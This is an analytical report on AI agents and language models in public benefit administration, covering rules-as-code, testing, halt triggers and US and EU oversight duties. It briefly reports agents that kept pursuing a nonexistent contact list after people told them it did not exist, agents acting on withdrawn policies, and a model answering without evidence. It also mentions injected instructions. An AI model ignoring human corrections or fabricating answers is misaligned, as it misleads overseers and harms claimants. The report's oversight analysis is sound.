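*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a case from a public experiment called the AI Village. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them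 it did not exist. The agents ran on models from several companies, so using different models did not prevent the mistake from spreading.

As a remedy, Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each item and on what evidence. In a benefits file, a note that a claimant missed an interview would then show whether an official wrote it, an attendance system recorded it, or an agent inferred it from an unanswered email. An agency could also require someone to check the source of an agent's note before basing an adverse decision on it.

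If a note turns out to be wrong, staff need to find the decisions that relied on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends the same for agents' memories: when evidence contradicts a stored item, it should be possible to trace the later claims and actions that depended on that item. For case notes, the file system would have to log each time an official or an agent reads one.

Such a log will list too many cases, because it records what an agent read, not whether it made a difference. When Zhan's team watched three coding agents revise a document, three pieces of outdated text led the system to flag 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board. It is reasonable for an agency to check some unaffected cases in order to find the affected ones. The log will still miss an official who heard about the note from a colleague.

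Marking the note as withdrawn is not enough either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two systems returned the old policy and ranked it above the new one, even though it was marked as no longer valid. One of the two did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. Agents using these systems took the action that the new policy prohibited in 43% of 1,620 trials, with no attacker involved.

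Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was outdated. Removing withdrawn records before the agent read anything lowered it to zero. The researchers suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. Case notes may have the same weakness, since "claimant committed fraud" is blunter than "earlier finding withdrawn pending review". An agency should therefore keep withdrawn notes for auditors and appeal judges, who need to see what went wrong, but its software should never pass them to an agent working on the case.

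## Letting the model write the rules instead of deciding the case

An agency can also use a language model once, before any case arrives, to turn the policy manual into code. Staff check and test the code, and a rule engine then applies it to every claim. Any mistake the model makes is then in a text that people can read, and it affects all the claims it applies to in the same way. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call this "Model as Author". In their version, a checking program rejects badly formed drafts, runs the others on cases with known answers and reports which decisions would change. A person must then adopt a draft before it takes effect.

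They tried this with one sentence, "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." In all five runs, the model produced a rule that passed six hidden test cases, though two of the runs needed one correction. A benefits manual is far harder, because it can run to thousands of pages and its exceptions often have their own exceptions.

### A test on New York City benefits

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark built from the plain-English rules of 82 benefits in New York City, from tax credits to housing. One model plays a household with invented details. The system under test has to work out which benefits the household qualifies for by asking as few questions as possible.

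Their own agent, ProADA, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code for each benefit before the conversation starts. The agent then runs the code on an empty record. The code stops at the first missing fact, such as whether the applicant is working. A model writes a question about that fact and stores the reply as one of the values the code accepts, and the code runs again. This repeats until the code reaches a yes or no. One job-training scheme takes young people who are homeless, have been in foster care or live in a household on food assistance, so an applicant who mentions foster care is not asked about food assistance.

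The F1 score in the table combines the share of eligible cases a system found with the share of its "eligible" verdicts that were right. A perfect system scores 100.

| System | F1 | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 38.1 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning step by step | 42.2 | 23.7 |
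| ProADA with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

ProADA was clearly better than the models that decided for themselves, but its average score of 55.6 is still poor. That average covers two sets of households. On the set that resembled the city's population, ProADA found 67% of the benefits that households qualified for, and 44% of its "eligible" verdicts were wrong. On the other set, which the researchers built to cover as many routes through the rules as possible, it found only 39%. Llama had a higher F1 than ProADA on that set (58.3 against 50.4), although more of its "eligible" verdicts were wrong.

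One of the researchers also played the agent on 39 decisions and got 35 right, so the task is feasible. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the code, and nobody checked it before ProADA used it, although the design depends on that check. Toles and colleagues report that a flaw in the code carried over into later conversations. They advise against letting AI make the final determination.

### The mistakes that models make in the code

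*AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Digital Government Hub report by Georgetown University's Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute, looks more closely at the mistakes. It covers experiments that ended in February 2025, mostly on Medicaid and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food.

In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Working from memory, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When a search program supplied passages from the states' policy documents, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long approval lasts in Georgia before a household must renew. The collection the program searched lacked the relevant passage, but the model answered anyway.

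In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o to write code that determines who in Georgia must register for work to receive SNAP benefits. They gave it the right policy excerpt and tried three methods: a short instruction, a detailed one, and a chain in which the model summarised the policy, sketched the logic and then wrote the code. The detailed instruction worked best, but the resulting code was only partly correct. In the chain, mistakes in each step carried over to the next.

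Some errors were obvious. One version crashed because it used the applicant's school status without asking for it. Others were harder to see. The chain's summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The sketch then exempted every caretaker, although the policy requires that the person cared for be incapacitated or under six.

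A crash delays the launch, but the other two mistakes could have determined the outcome of thousands of cases. One denies exemptions and the other grants too many, so they could offset each other and a halt trigger on the overall exemption rate might not fire. The study had no test cases from policy experts and didn't count errors, so it shows what kinds of mistake to expect but not how often they occur.

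*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal code that a model wrote in January 2024. It reports that three of the translations ran and looked plausible but contained errors that its authors noticed only while preparing the paper.

An agency can check a draft by having a model translate each finished rule back into a sentence and comparing it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may use which data. The check caught 26 of 31 errors, most of them planted, and 24 when the judge came from a different model family. In the errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. The rule that exempts every caretaker is an error of this kind,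 so back-translation can find some mistakes, but a draft that passes may still contain others.

### Testing the code before it decides anything

Testing the code on cases with known answers works better. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each computed line of a form. They ran the code on example returns with the right value for every line, and the model repeatedly rewrote the functions whose results differed. They then tested the code on returns that accountants had written separately and the model had never seen.

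| Model | Answers each return directly, with web search | Writes code once | Code repaired using general test feedback | Code repaired line by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Without web search, GPT-6 got only 38% of the returns right when it answered directly. But writing code didn't help by itself. Claude's untested code did worse than its direct answers with web search, and most of Claude's improvement came from testing and repairing the code. Neither repair method was best for every model.

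Han and colleagues report the perfect score for 51 returns, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The percentages in their results correspond to whole numbers of returns only if the direct answers covered 50 and the code 40, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. Tax forms are also unusually easy to code because their instructions tell ordinary people what to do line by line, which benefits manuals rarely do.

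Agencies can use old decisions as test cases, but those decisions include mistakes. Code tested against Michigan's fraud findings would have had to average quarterly wages to pass. It is safer for policy staff to write the test cases from the manual before they see the code, with at least one case on each side of every limit and exemption.

Invented test cases are far more efficient than a random sample. Finding an omission that affects 1 asylum summary in 1,000 would take about 3,000 random checks. If a written rule has lost an exemption that applies to 1 claimant in 1,000, one invented claimant who qualifies for it will always reveal the mistake.

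Toles and colleagues generated 10,000 households and found that a test set of 56 of them, with 305 household-benefit pairs, covered every route through the rules that the full 82,000 pairs covered. They traced these routes through code they had written by hand. An agency that traced routes through the model's own code would get no test for an exemption the model had left out, because the code would have no route for it.

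The benefit of testing disappears if the model writes new code for each case. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, gave models 100 invented tax cases and the relevant statutes. Answering directly, GPT-5 got 76 right and 24 wrong. When it had to write a program containing both the rules and the facts of each case, it got 53 right and 13 wrong, and the other 34 programs failed to give a usable answer. Its error rate among the answers it gave fell only from 24% to 20%. OpenAI's o3 did much better when it wrote programs, getting 75 right instead of 56.

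A failed program works as a small halt trigger, since the case can go to a person. But asking GPT-5 for two direct answers and accepting only those that matched gave 73 right, 9 wrong and 18 referrals, which is better on every count than having it write programs. Writing new code for every case also introduces new mistakes and prevents staff from reviewing the rules in advance.

A strong model may apply simple rules accurately without code. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a rule engine built by its own authors with eight models on eligibility rules. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, all the leading models scored 100%, while the cheaper GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. An agency that uses a leading model for rules like these would gain little accuracy from writing them as code. The stronger reason for doing so is that staff can repair the mistakes.

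### Finding and repairing every affected case

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. The 5,000 errors could all come from one misread rule in the code, or they could be unrelated mistakes by a model that decided each case.

| | One misread rule | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Found by a random audit of 400 | About 20, which lead to the rule | About 20 |
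| Finding the others | One search of the case database | Rereading up to 100,000 files |
| Correcting them | Fix the rule and rerun the cases | A new decision in each case |

Rereading every file at 20 minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 18 years of work for one person. If the readers caught 80% of the errors, 1,000 people would still have wrong decisions.

To find the cases affected by the misread rule, staff can run the old and corrected code on all 100,000 cases and list those whose outcome changes. This is more precise than searching for everyone the rule covers, because some of them would have had the same outcome under either version.

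The rerun works only if the records contain the facts that the corrected rule needs. Code that exempts all of Georgia's caretakers, for example, doesn't need to collect information about whom they care for, so the record of a wrongly exempted man might contain only the word "caretaker". The agency could list every caretaker at once but would have to write to each of them to find out who had been exempt by mistake. ProADA by design asks only for the facts its code needs, so a condition missing from the code also leaves a gap in the record. An agency could reduce the problem by keeping the whole conversation and asking a few questions that current rules don't require.

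Staff should also correct wrongful refusals and wrongful payments differently. The agency can pay people whom the old code wrongly refused as soon as the rerun identifies them. For people it wrongly paid, the rerun would produce a batch of adverse decisions, and a mistake in the new code would harm everyone in the batch. Those corrections need a volume cap, a sampled audit and an official's approval.

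Caps and audits would again work as they would have in Michigan, and a halt trigger can stop a single rule while the others keep running. If the agency keeps each version of the code and the facts of each case, staff can also reproduce any old decision without depending on a provider to keep an old model available.

### Tools that answer caseworkers' questions

A more common approach is to leave the rules in the manual and give staff a model that finds and explains them. On 8 May 2026, Code for America (2026), a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with Anthropic. The tool uses Anthropic's Claude model. A caseworker can ask, for example, how a change in a client's income affects their benefits, and get a plain-language answer based on federal, state and county policies, with sources and suggested next steps. In GovExec's *Anthropic, Code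 for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), Jana Rhyu, a vice president at Code for America, said that the user gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility".

The Navigator is therefore an assistant, with a more limited role than Nevada's drafting system. Caseworkers have good reason to want it. A 2025 federal law expanded SNAP's work requirements, the part of the rules that GPT-4o struggled to code for Georgia. The law also shifted more of the program's cost to states, based partly on their payment error rates.

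A wrong answer from the Navigator reaches one caseworker, who can check it against the cited source. Suppose caseworkers consult the tool in 20,000 of 100,000 cases, it gives a wrong answer in 5% of those, and they catch half of the mistakes. That leaves 500 wrong decisions, a tenth of the number that the misread rule caused. But the agency can't find those 500 by rerunning code, so it would need to store each question and answer with the case number. If staff learned that the tool had misstated the caretaker exemption, they could search for every question about caretakers. They would miss the cases in which a caseworker remembered the wrong answer and applied it without asking again.

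The two approaches can also work together. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) puts the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, into formal logic and uses them to check the reasons the agency gave in contested decisions. An agency could leave decisions to its staff and check each one against coded rules, which would show when a caseworker, with or without the Navigator's help, had applied a limit wrongly.

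Code for America and Anthropic plan to build more tools that review eligibility documents and draft letters to claimants. Reviewing documents would bring the model closer to the decision, because someone has to establish the facts before applying a rule to them.

### Evidence, judgement and reach

Code can compare a claimant's income with a limit, but it can't read a doctor's letter. Handschuh's team suggests that a model read such documents and report each fact with an exact quotation. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the document, and the rules decide whether to accept the fact. In a test on 376 contract documents, a model working alone failed to give an exact list for any of the 6 questions that required one. When the model only read the documents and the rules compiled the lists, the system answered all 10 questions correctly.

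The remaining errors are again varied. If 30,000 of the 100,000 cases depend on a document and the model misreads 4% of those, 1,200 scattered errors remain even if the rules are perfect. Quotations make these errors faster to find. If a person needs one minute to compare a reported fact with its quotation, checking all 30,000 takes 500 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for rereading the files. But checking quotations would not reveal a paragraph the model skipped, which is the same weakness as in the asylum summaries. The check can also be too strict. With one small model, it rejected so many correct facts that accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

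Rules that require discretion are harder to turn into code. A worker who quits an understaffed, unsafe workplace may deserve unemployment pay, but a manual can't specify exactly how unsafe the workplace must be. A model asked to code such a rule might set a threshold, such as two written complaints, that no legislature or agency approved. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or wrong rules. The BeNYfits scores avoid most of this problem because the researchers edited out phrases such as "may be eligible". An agency has to apply such phrases as written, so its code should be able to refer a case to an official as well as answer yes or no.

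The code should also refer a case when a fact is missing. ProADA had no way to continue when someone answered "I don't know". In Handschuh's rule language, a missing fact counts as unknown unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Michigan's logic trees treated an unanswered form as a sign of fraud. Even with accurate rules, eligible people can lose benefits because information is missing or wrong. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, notes that many people who lose benefits over missed interviews or application mistakes are eligible.

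Finally, coding a rule increases the harm that one misreading can do. A caseworker who misunderstands the caretaker exemption affects only her own clients, and a colleague may correct her. Code applies the misunderstanding to the whole state from the first day. The Georgetown researchers want agencies to share templates for coding their rules, which would save much duplicated work, but a condition missing from a shared template could be missing in several states at once. Each state should therefore test shared code against its own manual and start with its own cap. States could also publish the code. According to the Digital Government Hub report, no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source, so claimants' lawyers can't check it for missing conditions.

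## Official duties to monitor and stop AI systems

The main US federal policy on government AI exempts benefit rules that staff have written as code. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued this memorandum, known as M-25-21. It binds federal executive agencies but not the states, so it doesn't apply to the tools in Nevada and Colorado. MiDAS would have been exempt both as a state system and because it followed human-defined rules. The memorandum does apply to federal agencies' language models, whether or not an official approves the output.

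### What the memorandum requires

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud, preparing risk assessments of asylum seekers and allocating care under public health insurance. The presumption seems to cover Medicare's reviews of treatment requests.

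| Duty | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results; if it cannot inspect the model, query it and observe the outputs | None |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data, effects on people and costs; get an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of an official who accepts the risk | None |
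| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically | "where feasible" |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and act on it | None |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe against significant harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "when appropriate" |
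| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "where appropriate" |

Vought does not specify how often people should review the output, how many cases they should check or who should score them. The monitoring duty suits language models in one respect, because agencies must be able to detect changes to a system after launch, which would include a provider's unannounced update. The memorandum also counts it as a risk when AI "silently declines to take an action", which would cover claims that an agent never opens.

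An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with these practices. It must also have a plan to stop using AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but Vought doesn't define that level. A tool that gets 1% of cases wrong must stop if nobody has written its impact assessment, while one that gets 20% wrong can continue if its records are in order and the agency considers that error rate appropriate. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so claimants can't use it to challenge this.

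An agency can avoid these duties by documenting that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement in writing, on the grounds that meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The limit on a pilot's scale is the closest the memorandum comes to a volume cap, but it has no number.

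### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the records for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had posted no update.

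Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January, so some may have filled the gaps by April.

Inspectors general found gaps that had lasted longer. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), two of the five high-impact tools the inspector examined, all of which help select work for staff, had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to finish assessing its deployed high-impact tools by November, seven months after the deadline to stop using any that had not been assessed. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) also missed the deadline. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG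 Finds* reports that the department's inspector found 73 of the 82 AI uses it had listed for 2024 lacked the required security authorisation.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their tools, as the Department of Energy did in April with two Microsoft Copilot tools. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, more than half because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, suggested the simpler test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

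Her test would work better for assistants. If a federal agency used a system like Nevada's, the draft would clearly be a principal basis for the ruling when referees sign whatever they receive, but arguably not when they decide each appeal afresh. The label therefore depends on how closely officials check the drafts, which agencies rarely measure. An agency that overestimates how carefully its officials check would exempt itself from the monitoring that could have corrected the mistake.

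The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department moved a licence plate tool, which immigration officers had used since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted every entry about its safeguards. The department also retired a model, in use since 2019, that scored how likely people with pending immigration cases were to abscond. The inventory doesn't show whether it did so because of the deadline, because the scores were poor or for some other reason.

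In September the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Waivers under OMB's memorandum are more restricted, because the officer must recertify them every year and report them to OMB within 30 days. Few agencies had used one by April, perhaps because relabelling a tool is easier.

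### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act applies to the companies that make AI systems and to the public bodies and firms that use them, which the Act calls deployers. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum claims. The duties for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 without changing their substance, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

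Under Article 14, makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system in use. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the maker and the supervising authority.

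A European agency would have to stop using a system because of a risk to people, whereas an American one has to stop mainly because safeguards are missing. The European condition is closer to what a claimant cares about, but it is easier to avoid, because an agency that never scores its system's output may never have a reason to think anything is wrong. The American condition applies even if the agency hasn't scored the output.

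Neither text specifies an error rate at which a system must stop. The AI Act comes closer, since it requires makers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A deployer could treat any clear shortfall from that accuracy as a reason to suspend use. But makers measure accuracy on their own test cases, which may be easier than an agency's files.

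Stopping an agent is also less effective once other agents have read its work, as the *AIRLOCK* tests showed. Neither set of duties covers tracing what a stopped system has passed on.

### How many errors should stop a system

A single error limit for all government AI would make little sense. An error rate of 5% might be good for judging whether a worker had a sound reason to quit, but terrible for copying bank details. OMB could instead require each agency to set its own limit before launch. The limit would fit naturally in the impact assessment, where agencies already compare the expected benefit with their existing process and an official signs to accept the risk.

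States with food aid error rates above 6% will have to share the cost of that aid with the federal government, and the national average is close to 11%, according to Rachapudi and Knospe in *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*. The 6% threshold applies whether a person or a program made the mistake. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office asked OMB for guidance on auditing AI models and on performance metrics, but only with regard to privacy, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

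Suppose an agency's staff get 5% of cases wrong, and the agency accepts the same rate from an agent but wants to stop it if the rate reaches 8%. The trigger should have an 80% chance of firing at 8% and only a 5% chance of firing if the rate is still 5%. The number of cases to score is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03)² ≈ 383

The multipliers come from the normal distribution, in which 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average and 20% are more than 0.842 below it.

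In about 380 cases, an error rate of 5% would produce 19 errors on average, and a rate of 8% would produce about 30. The agency would stop the agent at the 27th error, even if the sample was unfinished. If a bad update pushed the error rate to 20%, the agency would probably stop the agent after about 135 cases.

The sample needed depends heavily on how small a rise the agency wants to notice.

| Error rate to detect, up from 5% | Cases to score with 5% false alarms | Cases to score with 0.5% false alarms |
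|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 | 5,800 |
| 7% | 820 | 1,500 |
| 8% | 380 | 690 |
| 10% | 150 | 265 |

The last column applies to agencies that repeat the check. Twelve monthly checks have a 46% chance of stopping a sound system at least once if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and about a 6% chance if it is 0.5%.

These figures are right only if the agency knows the 5% rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of its staff's work, it needs about 830 cases each from the staff and the agent. Scorers' mistakes also distort both rates, and the correction from Colorado's trial of AI help with unemployment claims applies here too.

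The harm done while the scorers work grows with the caseload. If they score 10 cases a day, they need 38 working days to score 380. In that time, an agent that decides 500 cases a day will decide 19,000 and, at an 8% error rate, make 570 more errors than the agency accepted. To keep the extra errors to 100, the agency would have to cap the agent at about 3,300 decisions until all 380 scores were in, which means scoring roughly one decision in nine.

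An agency could also watch the share of cases that the system denies, as in Medicare's AI review of treatment requests in six states. This measure needs no scorers and reacts faster, but it can miss errors that cancel out, such as wrongful denials offset by wrongful approvals.

### Counting errors by issue or by claim

Agencies also have to decide what counts as a case. The VA reported that it decided 94% of individual issues accurately but only 83% of whole claims, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. A veteran's claim can raise several issues, such as a knee injury and hearing loss, and a mistake on any of them makes the claim wrong. If every claim had three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of being right, about 83% of claims (0.94³) would be right.

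This match is only an illustration. Claims differ in their number of issues, and errors probably cluster, since an official who overlooks one medical report may get two issues wrong. If an error on one issue always meant errors on all the others in the claim, accuracy per claim would stay at 94% however many issues a claim had. The VA's figures describe the department's claims work and don't test an AI agent, although some of that work uses automated tools. The department credits one of these tools with helping to cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81.

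The unit an agency uses to measure accuracy could decide whether a system has to stop. With a 90% threshold like the one in Nevada's contract, a system with the VA's figures would pass if the agency counted issues and fail if it counted claims. The gap widens as tasks get longer. If mistakes were independent, an agent that takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time would complete only 82% of its cases without a mistake, and its vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

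Scorers can also save time by judging whole claims. If the error rate per issue rises from 5% to 8%, the share of three-issue claims with at least one error rises from 14% to 22%, which takes only about 140 claims to detect. Scorers still judge about as many issues as before, some 420, but they open 140 files instead of 380. If errors cluster in the same claims, the rise per claim is smaller and scorers need more files.

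An agency should base the halt trigger on whole claims, because one wrong answer out of three may still cost a veteran part of a monthly payment. Scorers should also record errors by issue so that staff know what to fix. The food-aid limit counts dollars, which gives large mistakes more weight but is a poor measure of how many families received the wrong amount.

### Who will do the scoring

Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the Social Security Administration, told a conference in June 2026 that agents are "nondeterministic" and can do unexpected things. Agencies "must be sampling in production", he said, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. He wants the samples to show whether a tool works as the agency expects and whether outsiders are trying to manipulate it with inserted instructions. MeriTalk's report gives no sample size or error rate at which the agency would stop a tool.

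Peltier is right about sampling, and providers' updates are another reason to keep doing it. But random samples usually miss rare events such as attacks, so the agency also needs to search all conversations for suspicious text.

Some officials doubt that agencies have enough people for closer supervision. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, as saying of the human in the loop that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was speaking about IT and network security, not benefit claims. He would let AI agents work and report back afterwards, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping people in the loop at the same event.

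Rojas's argument, applied to casework, supports replacing some sign-offs with samples. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and an official needs 20 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 3,300 hours. Scoring a sample of 380 takes about 127 hours, but at a 5% error rate the scorers would see about 19 of the 500 wrong decisions. The agency could keep sign-off for adverse decisions and sample 380 of the rest. If 1,500 decisions were adverse, this would take about 630 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to check every decision.

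Rojas would let agents run without a person only in an agency with "a really good risk management framework", but USDA's inspector general had found that the department put adopting AI ahead of security and governance. Staff cuts also remove the people who could build the monitoring. FedTech cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the IRS lost 63 employees who had been working on AI.

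The company Promise sells agencies an agent that reviews applications for help with energy bills. According to Promise employees Rachapudi and Knospe, the agent reads income documents, applies the program's rules and proposes a result, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. Staff check the results of simple cases and review complex ones in full. The company claims that the agent takes under two minutes per case, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a person, and that it sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month.

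Promise doesn't name the agency or disclose whether staff check every simple case or only a sample. Its cost figures suggest that they do less than a full check. A human review costs four times as much as the agent's, so if staff fully repeated each review, the agency would pay 25% more than for human review alone. A quick check of every case would still save money but may miss more errors.

The company also reports "precision above 96%" in quality reviews, compared with about 90% for human reviewers, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of case. Suppose a quarter of applications are complex, and people get 95% of the simple ones and 75% of the complex ones right. Their overall accuracy would be 90%. An agent that handled only the simple applications, with 96% accuracy, would be one point better than people on those applications, not six.

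Precision normally means the share of positive results that are correct. If Promise uses the word in that sense, the figure covers only households that the agent recommended for aid, not eligible households that it missed. An agency considering the product should ask how many results staff scored, how they chose them, and how many of the sampled households the agent had not recommended.
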